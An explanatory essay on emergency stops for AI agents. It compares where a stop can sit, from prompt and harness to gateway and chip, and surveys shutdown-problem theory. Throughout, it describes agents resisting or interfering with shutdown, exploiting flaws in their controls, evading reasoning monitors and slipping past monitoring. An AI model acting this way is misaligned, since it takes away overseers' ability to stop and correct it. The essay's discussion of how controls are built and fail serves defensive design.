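- No program can tamper with the check.
- The check is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Suppose the payment company's gateway refuses calls from halted agents, but one of the 10 hosts also has a direct connection to the payment service. The first condition fails because agents on that host can pay without going through the gateway. The second condition fails if the agents can edit the gateway's stop record.

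The third condition rules out many harnesses because they may contain thousands of lines of code. A separate stop check can be tiny. If its only inputs are which of the 40 agents is calling and whether a halt covers that agent, it has 80 cases, and the company can test them all. A language model can't meet this condition, because nobody can test every response it might give. A model can still monitor the agents and raise an alarm, but a simple rule should decide whether to refuse a call.

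### Separating control from safety

IEC 61511, the safety standard for refineries and other process plants, covers the same problem in physical equipment. A control system runs the plant by adjusting valves and pumps, and a second system shuts it down when, for example, the pressure rises too far. The two must be independent enough that the control system can't compromise the shutdown, unless the control system also meets the standard's requirements for safety equipment.

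The standard particularly cautions against sharing a part whose failure would both cause the emergency and disable the response. For example, if the control and safety systems read the same pressure sensor and it sticks at a low value, the control system keeps pumping and the safety system never reacts.

In the payment company, the harness is the control system, so a bug that makes it hang can also disable a stop built into it. Other shared parts are easier to overlook. For example, the gateway may run on its own server but get its rules from a code repository that a coding agent maintains. The agent can't log in to the gateway, but its edits would reach the gateway in the next routine update. The company therefore has to keep agents from changing anything the stop depends on, including the repository, the update program and the administrators' accounts.

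Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, made a related argument in an essay on November 23, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he wants engineers to build systems that control outcomes whatever is running inside them. He compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort behind the main brakes and the steering. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI models push toward their objective and go through any gap in their boundaries. Garman has a commercial interest, since AWS sells the infrastructure for such boundaries. But ISO also treats the emergency stop as a backup, and his comparison supports separating the stop from the system, because a traditional hand brake pulls a cable and still works when the main brakes have lost their hydraulic fluid.

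Garman also wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. That upper limit is too high when the operator manages the stop, because an agent running with the gateway administrator's permissions can lift a halt. The administrator needs a separate account, which no agent can use, for managing the gateway.

### Seven places for a stop

The places in this table run outward from the model's own instructions to the hardware.

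| Place | What it can stop | What it depends on | What the agent must not be able to write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| an instruction in the prompt | the model's next choices | the model's response to the text | the instruction |
| a check in the harness | tool calls that the harness executes | a harness that works properly | the harness's code, settings and stop record |
| another process on the same machine | the harness and the programs it started there | the operating system's separation of user accounts | the watching program, its settings and its account |
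| the host beneath a virtual machine | everything inside that virtual machine | the software that separates the virtual machine from its host | the host and the system that manages virtual machines |
| a gateway that holds the credentials | every action that needs those credentials | the absence of any other route or credential | the gateway's rules, stop record and keys |
| the service that runs the model | new choices by every agent that uses it | the absence of another model to switch to | the service's settings and access list |
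| the chip | computation on that chip | a control signal or licence from outside | the keys and policies that govern the chip |

### Text that the model has to obey

The payment company could add "stop if a supplier's bank details have changed" to its agents' instructions. This takes almost no work, and a model may recognise a suspicious invoice that no simple rule would catch. But the instruction works only if the model follows it, so it meets none of Anderson's three conditions.

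When someone else's agent attacks a website, the site's operator can change the pages the agent reads but not the agent's harness or model. The operator may have no better option than to put a message in those pages meant to stop the agent. KillBench, the benchmark in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measures how often such a message makes a malicious agent stop.

The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for security flaws. They put a stop message in the second page of every run, so every agent that hadn't already refused the task received it. They compared four kinds of message:

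- a direct order to stop;
- a legal notice citing computer-crime laws;
- a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to trigger a refusal;
- AutoGuard, a text chosen by automated search to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

AutoGuard halted 47.1% of runs on first reading, averaged over 13 combinations of model and set-up and excluding runs that agents refused before seeing a message. The direct order halted 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised characters 3.7%.

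The results behind the averages differ widely between models, and a site operator can't know which agent is visiting. AutoGuard halted 98.1% of runs by agents that used Grok-4.3 and could process images. Its average fell to 16.4% when an agent's own instructions conflicted with the stop message. The legal notice halted 73% of runs by a standard agent on GPT-5.2, but only 0.2% on a model with its safety training removed.

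The messages also stopped agents doing legitimate work. The researchers tested this with 250 ordinary tasks on GPT-5.2:

| Message | Harmful runs halted on first reading | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | not applicable | 78.7% |
| direct order | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| optimised characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

(The middle column counts all harmful runs, including those that the agent refused before reading the message.)

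The direct order therefore works mostly by stopping any agent that reads it. The researchers suggest limiting the messages to sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads, where fewer legitimate agents would see them.

The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between messages mean little. The results also overstate how well the messages would work on a real website, where an agent may never load the page containing the message. A company that controls its agents' harness and gateway has no reason to rely on this kind of stop, because the gateway can refuse calls regardless of what the model decides.

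### From the harness to the model service

A check in the harness is ordinary code, so it gives the same result each time. It can use everything the harness has, including the invoice and the model's stated reason for paying it. But many agents can run commands on the computer where the harness runs, and if those commands run under the harness's user account, the agent can usually write to the harness's files too.

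A monitoring program running under another account can stop the harness and every process it has started. The operating system keeps the two accounts separate, but an administrator can override this. An agent with administrator rights can therefore change the monitoring program, however well it is written.

A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on a real host, restores the separation. An agent with administrator rights inside it can change anything there, but the host can still pause the virtual machine, cut its network connection or shut it down. Pausing also preserves the contents of its memory for investigators. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026), by an AWS engineer, compares containing an agent from outside to keeping it in a box with a lid. Firecracker, free software that AWS released in 2018, makes small virtual machines easy to create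 and manage (Brooker, 2025, *Seven Years of Firecracker*). The payment company could give each of its 40 agents a virtual machine and stop any one of them without touching the others. The agents must hold no credentials for the system that creates virtual machines, because a stopped agent's script running elsewhere could use them to start a new one.

A gateway that holds the credentials protects the money more directly than revocation does. The harness sends the payment instruction without a token, and the gateway checks the stop record before adding the token and forwarding the instruction. Since the agent never has the token, it can't pass a copy to a script, and the company doesn't have to wait for a revocation to take effect. As with revocation, actions that need no credential can continue.

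The stop can also sit further out, in the service that runs the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on August 20, 2026, and that formal guidance will later replace it. The NCSC wants organisations to keep an emergency shutdown that lets them quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A month earlier, a government-backed assessment had found 19 instances in 10 evaluation runs of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations.

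The NCSC also grades isolation on two four-level scales, according to DIGIT. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to no outside access with a locally hosted model, and the computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. These levels affect how easily an organisation can stop its agents. Switching off dedicated hardware stops only the agents, and a company that hosts its own model can cut off their access to it without asking a provider.

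An enforcement point generally has less information the further it is from the model. The harness has the invoice, the gateway has the payee and the amount, and a chip has only the numbers it is processing. It therefore makes sense to monitor for problems close to the agent and enforce the stop further out. The payment company would do best to stop payments at the gateway and everything else at the host beneath the virtual machines.

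A control placed outside the system can still have gaps. The NCSC warns that agents may discover and exploit weak settings or flaws in the controls around them, as OpenAI's agents did in the company's September tests. Outside testers can find some of these gaps before agents do. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has patched only some of them.

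### Stops in and beside the chip

The term "hardware kill switch" covers two different designs. One uses a separate chip, placed next to the processors that run agents, to cut an agent's connections. The other makes the AI chip itself stop computing.

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, which belongs to the first kind. NVIDIA said that agents in recent incidents had got around application-layer controls, and that companies need a boundary outside both the model and the harness. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a chip that handles a server's network traffic). In one NVIDIA design, this chip sits between an agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

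The operator writes policies on what each agent may do, and Sentry blocks traffic that violates them or cuts off the agent. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that Sentry should keep working even if an agent takes over its host's operating system. This does separate control from safety, but one company supplies both, so a flaw common to its products could affect both. Sentry also depends on well-written policies and reliable detection of violations. It is closer to the gateway in the table than to an off-switch in the chip, because the graphics processors that run the model keep computing for everyone else.

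AI chips with a built-in stop exist only as proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an operating licence that an AI chip would have to renew at intervals. A regulator could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds this idea into the circuits. He had earlier proposed a licence check in firmware, the chip's built-in software, using security hardware that chips already have. That would be the fastest version to introduce, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it. The new design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip, and each works as follows:

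1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry, then increases the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops the piece of the chip's logic that it controls, such as a switch that routes data, and the overall computation fails.

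The blocks depend on license renewal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Their number makes tampering hard, since anyone trying to use an unlicensed chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100 chip.

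This design suits a different emergency from the payment company's. Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, for example by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. If the chips behind the payment agents had just received a licence for a full day's work, the agents could make another 345,600 calls before the chips stopped. The licence limits operations rather than hours, so at half the workload it would last two days. Scripts on the company's own hosts would keep running even after the chips stopped, because those hosts use ordinary processors.

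*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic, because it disrupts other work on the same system and not every threat requires a complete halt. It adds that earlier proposals mainly guard against people who shouldn't have the chip, not against a model already running on it. The paper proposes hardware that the model can't reach and that slows AI work when necessary. Slowing the payment agents to a tenth of their speed would give staff more time to investigate, but it wouldn't be an emergency stop, because the agents would still make 24 calls a minute.

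| Control | Status | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| a cloud provider suspends an account | in use | the customer's own machines, and work that moves to another provider |
| Sentry | announced in September 2026 as part of a reference design; needs supported hardware | agents whose traffic doesn't pass through the separate chip |
| licence check in firmware | proposed | chips without the check |
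| security blocks in the chip | proposed | all chips made without them |
| hardware throttling | proposed | the same work, more slowly |

### Misuse, outages and chips out of reach

Whoever controls the licences for most new AI chips has power over everyone who uses those chips. A government could threaten a rival's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Petrie leaves open who would decide, but mentions national regulators or the countries in an international agreement as candidates. To limit misuse, he suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

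How well this works depends on the number of signatures. The parties stop the chips by withholding their signatures, so if a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* parties, any

*n* − *k* + 1

of them can stop every chip. With five parties and five required signatures, each party can do it alone. If one signature is enough, a stop needs all five to refuse. Requiring three means that three have to refuse, which seems a reasonable balance for a stop this wide. At the payment company, where a false alarm only delays some invoices, it was better to let one person stop the agents.

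The licensing system itself could fail or be attacked. A thief who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends backups in several places, secure hardware for the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems. They list securing the switch as an open research question.

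An ordinary network failure could also stop chips by preventing them from renewing their licences. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and planning other ways to deliver new ones, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. But chips that can work through a three-day outage can also keep working for three days after someone decides to stop them. A chip-level stop therefore can't replace a fast one at a gateway or a host.

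The hardest objection to answer is that copies of the system can run elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a cloud provider's customers can move to a country with weaker rules, and that the provider has no control over machines its customers own. Security blocks would cover customer-owned machines, but only new ones. Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace existing ones.

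He cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, chips without them would provide half the total ten months after production began, and a tenth after about 33 months. However, those older chips would still exist, and running a few copies of a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett and Scher ask how widely AI could spread before an off-switch became infeasible, and whether openly releasing a particular model would be enough to make it so.

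A gateway can refuse a copy's actions wherever the copy runs, but this only partly solves the problem. If the copy attacks another organisation's computers, that organisation has to keep it out with its own defences, or someone has to find the hardware running the copy and switch it off.

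## Whether the system has a reason to resist being stopped

Avoiding a stop usually helps an agent reach its goal, which makes the agent more likely to look for gaps in the stop. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the payment company trains an agent to pay as many invoices as it can by evening. If someone halts it at noon, it pays about half as many. Deleting the halt record would therefore raise its score, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

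In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) treats an agent as having a reason to resist being stopped if it acts as if it knew about its off switch and wanted to reach a goal. The agent doesn't need to have feelings about being switched off. To resist, it also needs some means of interfering. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, almost certainly lacks both the knowledge and the means, so its goal doesn't affect whether people can switch it off.

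A formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues suggests that most goals favour staying on, because shutting down leads to one outcome while staying on leaves many open. If an agent can reach nine outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, and its goal ranks the ten at random, shutdown comes first one time in ten. But training doesn't produce goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what most possible goals favour is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

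### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would leave its own off switch alone. Their robot aims only to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a payment agent has an invoice from a new supplier. Paying it is worth +10 to the company if the invoice is genuine, which has probability 0.6, and −20 if it is fraudulent, which has probability 0.4. The agent's options are worth, on average:

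- paying at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a clerk who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the clerk blocks the payment in exactly the cases where it would do harm. If she errs with probability *e*, she blocks some good payments and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

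This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%, so the clerk can be wrong quite often before the agent does better without her.

An agent certain that the invoice is genuine gains nothing by deferring and loses 10*e* on average. The more confident the agent, the fewer errors by the clerk it takes to make bypassing her the better choice:

| Agent's probability that the invoice is genuine | Best option without the clerk | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if *e* is below |
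|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | switch off, worth 0 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.9 | pay, worth 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | pay, worth 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 1 | pay, worth 10 | 10 − 10*e* | no value of *e* |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain about the action has no reason to bypass such a person, but it does have a reason if she might err. Bypassing the person is sometimes right, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

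But the agent's confidence can be misplaced. If a forged invoice convinces it that the supplier is genuine, the agent has the least reason to defer when the company most needs it to.

The way people err also matters, and the fixed *e* above simplifies it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) instead assumes that an irrational person always picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns the person's preferences from what she communicates. If she sometimes errs, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it allows for uncertainty about what she wants.

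Benavoli and colleagues also find a problem in how companies collect preferences for training language models. People usually have to pick the better of two answers, even when they can't rank them. These forced choices vary from one occasion to the next and look like errors, which gives an overconfident agent a reason to bypass human judgment. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would remove that source of apparent error.

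*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even when it shares a rational person's goals, if the two have different information. For example, an agent that has seen a delivery note might bypass a clerk who would refuse the payment because they haven't seen the note. Some obvious remedies can strengthen the agent's reason to avoid shutdown.

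All these versions assume that the agent is trying to benefit the person. If an agent is instead scored on the number of invoices paid, the clerk's refusal only lowers its score, however good her judgement is.

### Learning from interruptions

Experience can also give an agent a reason to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and reward. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent going out, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go outside. A robot able to disable its off switch might learn to do so instead. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training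 record is likely to distort the learning as well.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. During an interruption, the agent follows a fixed policy, such as standing still. The agent counts as safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

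Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning what an action is worth. Both add the reward just received to an estimate of what comes next. Q-learning bases that estimate on the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Suppose the robot has just gone outside. Its best next action, carrying a box, is worth 1, but half the time an interruption forces it back inside for 0. Under Q-learning, going outside is still worth 1, more than the 0.6 for sorting. Under Sarsa, it is worth 0.5, so the robot stays indoors. Sarsa passes the test if it is changed slightly to base the estimate on an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen, even when an interruption forces a different one.

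The guarantee comes at a price that an emergency stop can't accept. To learn properly, the agent has to keep trying every action in every situation, so it must sometimes ignore the button during training. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of obeying at step *t* is

1 − *c* / log *t*,

where *c* is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. With *c* = 1, an agent that had trained for a million steps would still choose its own action at about 7% of steps while someone held the button down. A smaller constant lowers that share but slows the exploration. An agent that has finished learning can obey every time.

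The proof for Q-learning covers only settings with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. Language models mostly learn by other methods, so for them the proof can guide the design of rewards but doesn't guarantee safe interruptibility. Safe interruptibility is also harder to achieve with several agents. If the 40 payment agents learned together, interrupting one could change what all of them learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem. But high capability doesn't by itself lead to resistance. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that designers could build a safely interruptible version of even an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

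### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley considers an agent that has finished training and can influence its own shutdown button. He wants it to shut down when someone presses the button, to try neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Three theorems make precise why this combination is difficult:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press. One that prefers a press will try to cause it.
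- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a cost now to influence the button later. The more patient it is, the higher the cost it will accept.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the stop button. Interfering with the button would cut that chance to 10%. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and interfering is worth 9.4, so the agent interferes.

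Now suppose that the agent loses 1 today by interfering, while the gain of 2.4 comes next month. An agent that counts next month's gains at 30% of their value would leave the button alone, because 0.72 is less than 1. At 90%, the gain counts as 2.16, and the agent would interfere. The company could make its agents safer by having them give less weight to future gains, but an agent that hardly counts next month is bad at planning next month's payments.

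The theorems hold only under certain conditions, so a designer who wants to avoid their conclusions has to build an agent that violates at least one condition. One condition is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems leave out the request to stop. His dog prefers to eat nasty things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about consequences should expect worse results from continuing. And an agent that respects people's wishes would mind tampering with the button after a request, which violates Thornley's condition.

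This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training produces agents with such preferences. Thornley expects it to remain difficult to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of that and still be far from causing a catastrophe after an explicit warning. But an emergency stop also has to work in less extreme cases. An agent deceived by a forged invoice might treat a halt as the clerk's mistake, even if it generally respects her wishes.

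In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Perez cautions that the test scenarios were stylised and that nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. Thorstad adds that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in several models.

### No preference between shorter and longer runs

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would rather pay 100 invoices in two hours than 90, but it has no preference between a two-hour run and a three-hour run, however many invoices it would pay in each. A stop only shortens the run, so the agent has no reason to resist it.

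This lack of preference has to persist when one option improves slightly, which ordinary indifference does not. An agent that is indifferent between paying 100 invoices in two hours and 150 in three would prefer the longer run if it included one more invoice, so it would have a reason to prolong its work. Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares collecting coins and can press a button that lengthens the game. The reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length, so it learns to choose at random. The researchers measured two things. Neutrality is

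−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins collected as a share of the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't reflect what an agent loses by sometimes choosing a shorter run. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 9. An agent that chooses each half the time collects 5 on average, while an ordinary agent lengthens every run and collects 9. Both score full marks for usefulness. If the long run offers 99 coins, the averages are 50 and 99.

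This matters more when the agent's job includes deciding how long to run. The payment company sets its agents' hours, so it would probably lose little. An agent that keeps a website online is different because preventing its own crashes is part of its job.

### Ranking the stop above everything else

A designer could also give the agent a bonus for obeying a stop, but Benavoli and colleagues show that no fixed bonus is enough when the amount of work has no upper limit. Suppose each finished task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 100. An agent with 5 tasks left can gain at most 50 by ignoring the stop, so it obeys. With 20 tasks left, it could gain 200, so it would ignore the stop. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

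One proposal is to give the stop command lexical priority over the agent's work. The agent gives each option two scores, the first being 1 if the option complies with the current command and 0 if it doesn't, and the second being the value of the work. It compares the second scores only when the first are equal. After a stop order, shutting down with nothing finished scores (1, 0), which beats defying the order to finish a million tasks at (0, 10,000,000). When nobody has ordered a stop, staying on gets the 1 for compliance, so the agent has no reason to shut itself down. The agent's preferences therefore follow ISO's rule that an emergency stop overrides every other function.

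An agent would have trouble learning this ranking from examples, because what people prefer depends on the command they have given. If people wanted the system to stay on in 90% of the examples, and the examples don't record whether someone had ordered a stop, the agent learns to prefer staying on in every case. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build the ranking in and let the agent learn only the value of the work. They leave how to do this to future research.

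Absolute priority also causes problems when the agent is uncertain. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all, since every trip carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a stop command is much clearer than "do not kill". Even so, an agent unsure whether a message was a stop order might do no work until it was sure.

The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't rule out an agent that acts now to prevent someone from ordering a stop later. Obeying a stop order immediately is safe only if someone or something else can bring the work to a safe state, as a pilot does when an aircraft's autopilot switches off.

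Perez describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer that goes further and makes being switched off the agent's main goal. A weak system can't achieve this, so it does its assigned work instead. A system capable of defeating its containment would switch itself off. Perez notes that the scheme depends on developers not then building anything stronger. Such an agent might also misbehave to make people switch it off, which Thornley's ban on causing the button press would rule out.

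### Training as an extra layer

The payment company can apply some of this now by scoring agents on whether payments are correct instead of how many they make by evening, and by rewarding them for asking when they are unsure. Both should weaken the incentive to resist, but the company can't look inside a trained agent to confirm that they have.

An agent that obeys a shutdown command may still leave sub-agents running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any sub-agents have shut down too.

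Training an agent to obey can make it vulnerable to impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent should therefore obey only authenticated orders. Orseau and Armstrong allow for this by letting designers specify which signals interrupt the agent, such as a digitally signed message.

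Suppose training makes the agents cooperate with 99% of stops, and the gateway works in 99% of them. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 stops. But an agent with a reason to resist is also the one most likely to have looked for a way around the gateway, so both could fail much more often than that.

Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, and the company should design its gateway and hosts assuming that the agents won't cooperate. It can test this in drills by replacing a few agents with a simple program that ignores the halt. If any of the program's test payments go through after the halt should have taken effect, the stop depends on the agents' cooperation.

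## Who may order a stop, on what evidence, and what the law requires

A gateway can refuse every call from 40 agents within a minute of a halt order, but someone first has to decide to send the order. Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice, and that the phrase "kill switch" hides the difficult part of it. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people technically interrupt?
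- Who has the authority to stop what?
- What evidence justifies stopping?
- Whose knowledge counts when people make the decision and when they review it later?

Engineers can determine what people are able to interrupt, but companies and legislatures have to decide who may order a stop, on what evidence, and what the law requires. So far, they have done much less of their part than engineers have.

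### From an alert to a stop at OpenAI

OpenAI rewrote its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the path from a suspicious action to a pause:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to slower and more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
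3. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring brings concerning activity to light. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the activity.

The procedure therefore allows up to 30 minutes for an alert to arrive and another 30 for staff to check it. If the payment company copied it, its 40 agents could make 7,200 calls in each half-hour. Delivering the stop by lease would then take up to 42 seconds and allow at most 168 more calls, so the company would prevent far more calls by deciding faster than by delivering the order faster.

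According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, paged responders can end the experiment, so they don't have to wait the full 30 minutes. That limit is for responders who are still unsure, and it covers only the time spent checking the alarm. Goryachev (2026), a consultant, points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI has published no figure for the total time from first alert to stopped agent.

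The nearest public figure is 5 hours and 34 minutes, from the incident itself under the old procedure. On July 19 a security monitor raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the agents' runs at 17:37. In between, the agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's own systems. In the same time, the 40 payment agents would have made 80,160 calls. OpenAI had blocked new runs by July 20, but its table of events does not show when the last run ended. Members of Congress had asked for that time in the *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Congressman Greg Casar, 2026).

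OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a plan for monitoring with several levels of response, "with the end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues," so that no person would have to order the stop. The company repeated that aim in a September 2 letter to Casar and his colleague Doris Matsui, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

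Two intermediate steps were under development in August. One would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged don't respond within a short time. This is a sensible default, because otherwise an agent could keep running because someone slept through a page. The other is a tool that finds and halts evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task, so responders don't have to search for each run.

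### A thousand false alarms a day

A rule that makes people stop whatever they can't clear is workable only if there are few false alarms. Suppose a provider monitors a million sessions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The number of false alarms is

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Even if the monitor catches all 10 dangerous sessions, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. People who see 100 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms quickly, including the real ones.

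| Share of harmless sessions flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

A second check on the flagged sessions helps a lot. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and still flags 9 of the 10 dangerous sessions, staff receive 19 alarms, nearly half of them genuine. However, nobody looks at the tenth dangerous session. OpenAI uses the same idea when it follows detectors that are cheap to run with more expensive investigators.

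The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped the monitoring in all 10 trials. If the monitor had missed each attack at random half the time, an attack would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in all 10. The misses were evidently systematic, so running the same monitor again would have caught few of those attacks.

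The lack of an alert from a monitor is also weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when the model can hide what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of Astra's class could, under adversarial conditions, evade the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade them, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. Still, a stop shouldn't always have to wait for the monitor, and a clerk who sees a wrong payment also needs a way to order one.

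### Automatic stops for narrow scopes, people for wide ones

An alarm that triggers a larger stop needs to be more reliable. If 1% of alarms are genuine, stopping on an alarm is worthwhile when a correct stop prevents more than 99 times the harm that a false stop causes. If a false stop of one session costs $2 in lost work, the threshold is $198, which one fraudulent payment can easily exceed. If a false stop of the provider's whole service costs $2 million, the threshold is $198 million, so an alarm about a single session can hardly justify stopping the service.

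A program can therefore stop one session on weak evidence. It acts within a second, and a person can review the case afterwards. If the payment company's gateway holds a flagged agent for the 30 minutes that staff need to check it, a false alarm delays 180 calls, while an agent that was correctly flagged does no further damage. This seems better than OpenAI's published rule, under which the activity may continue while people investigate. An exception is an agent whose work becomes dangerous when interrupted.

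People deciding on a wide stop can gather evidence that the monitor doesn't have. They can call a supplier, ask another customer whether the same thing is happening there, or notice that 30 alarms began after one software update. They can also recognise when someone has triggered alarms on purpose. If an automatic rule halts the whole company whenever three agents trip an alarm, anyone who learns how to trip those alarms can shut the company down without stealing a key.

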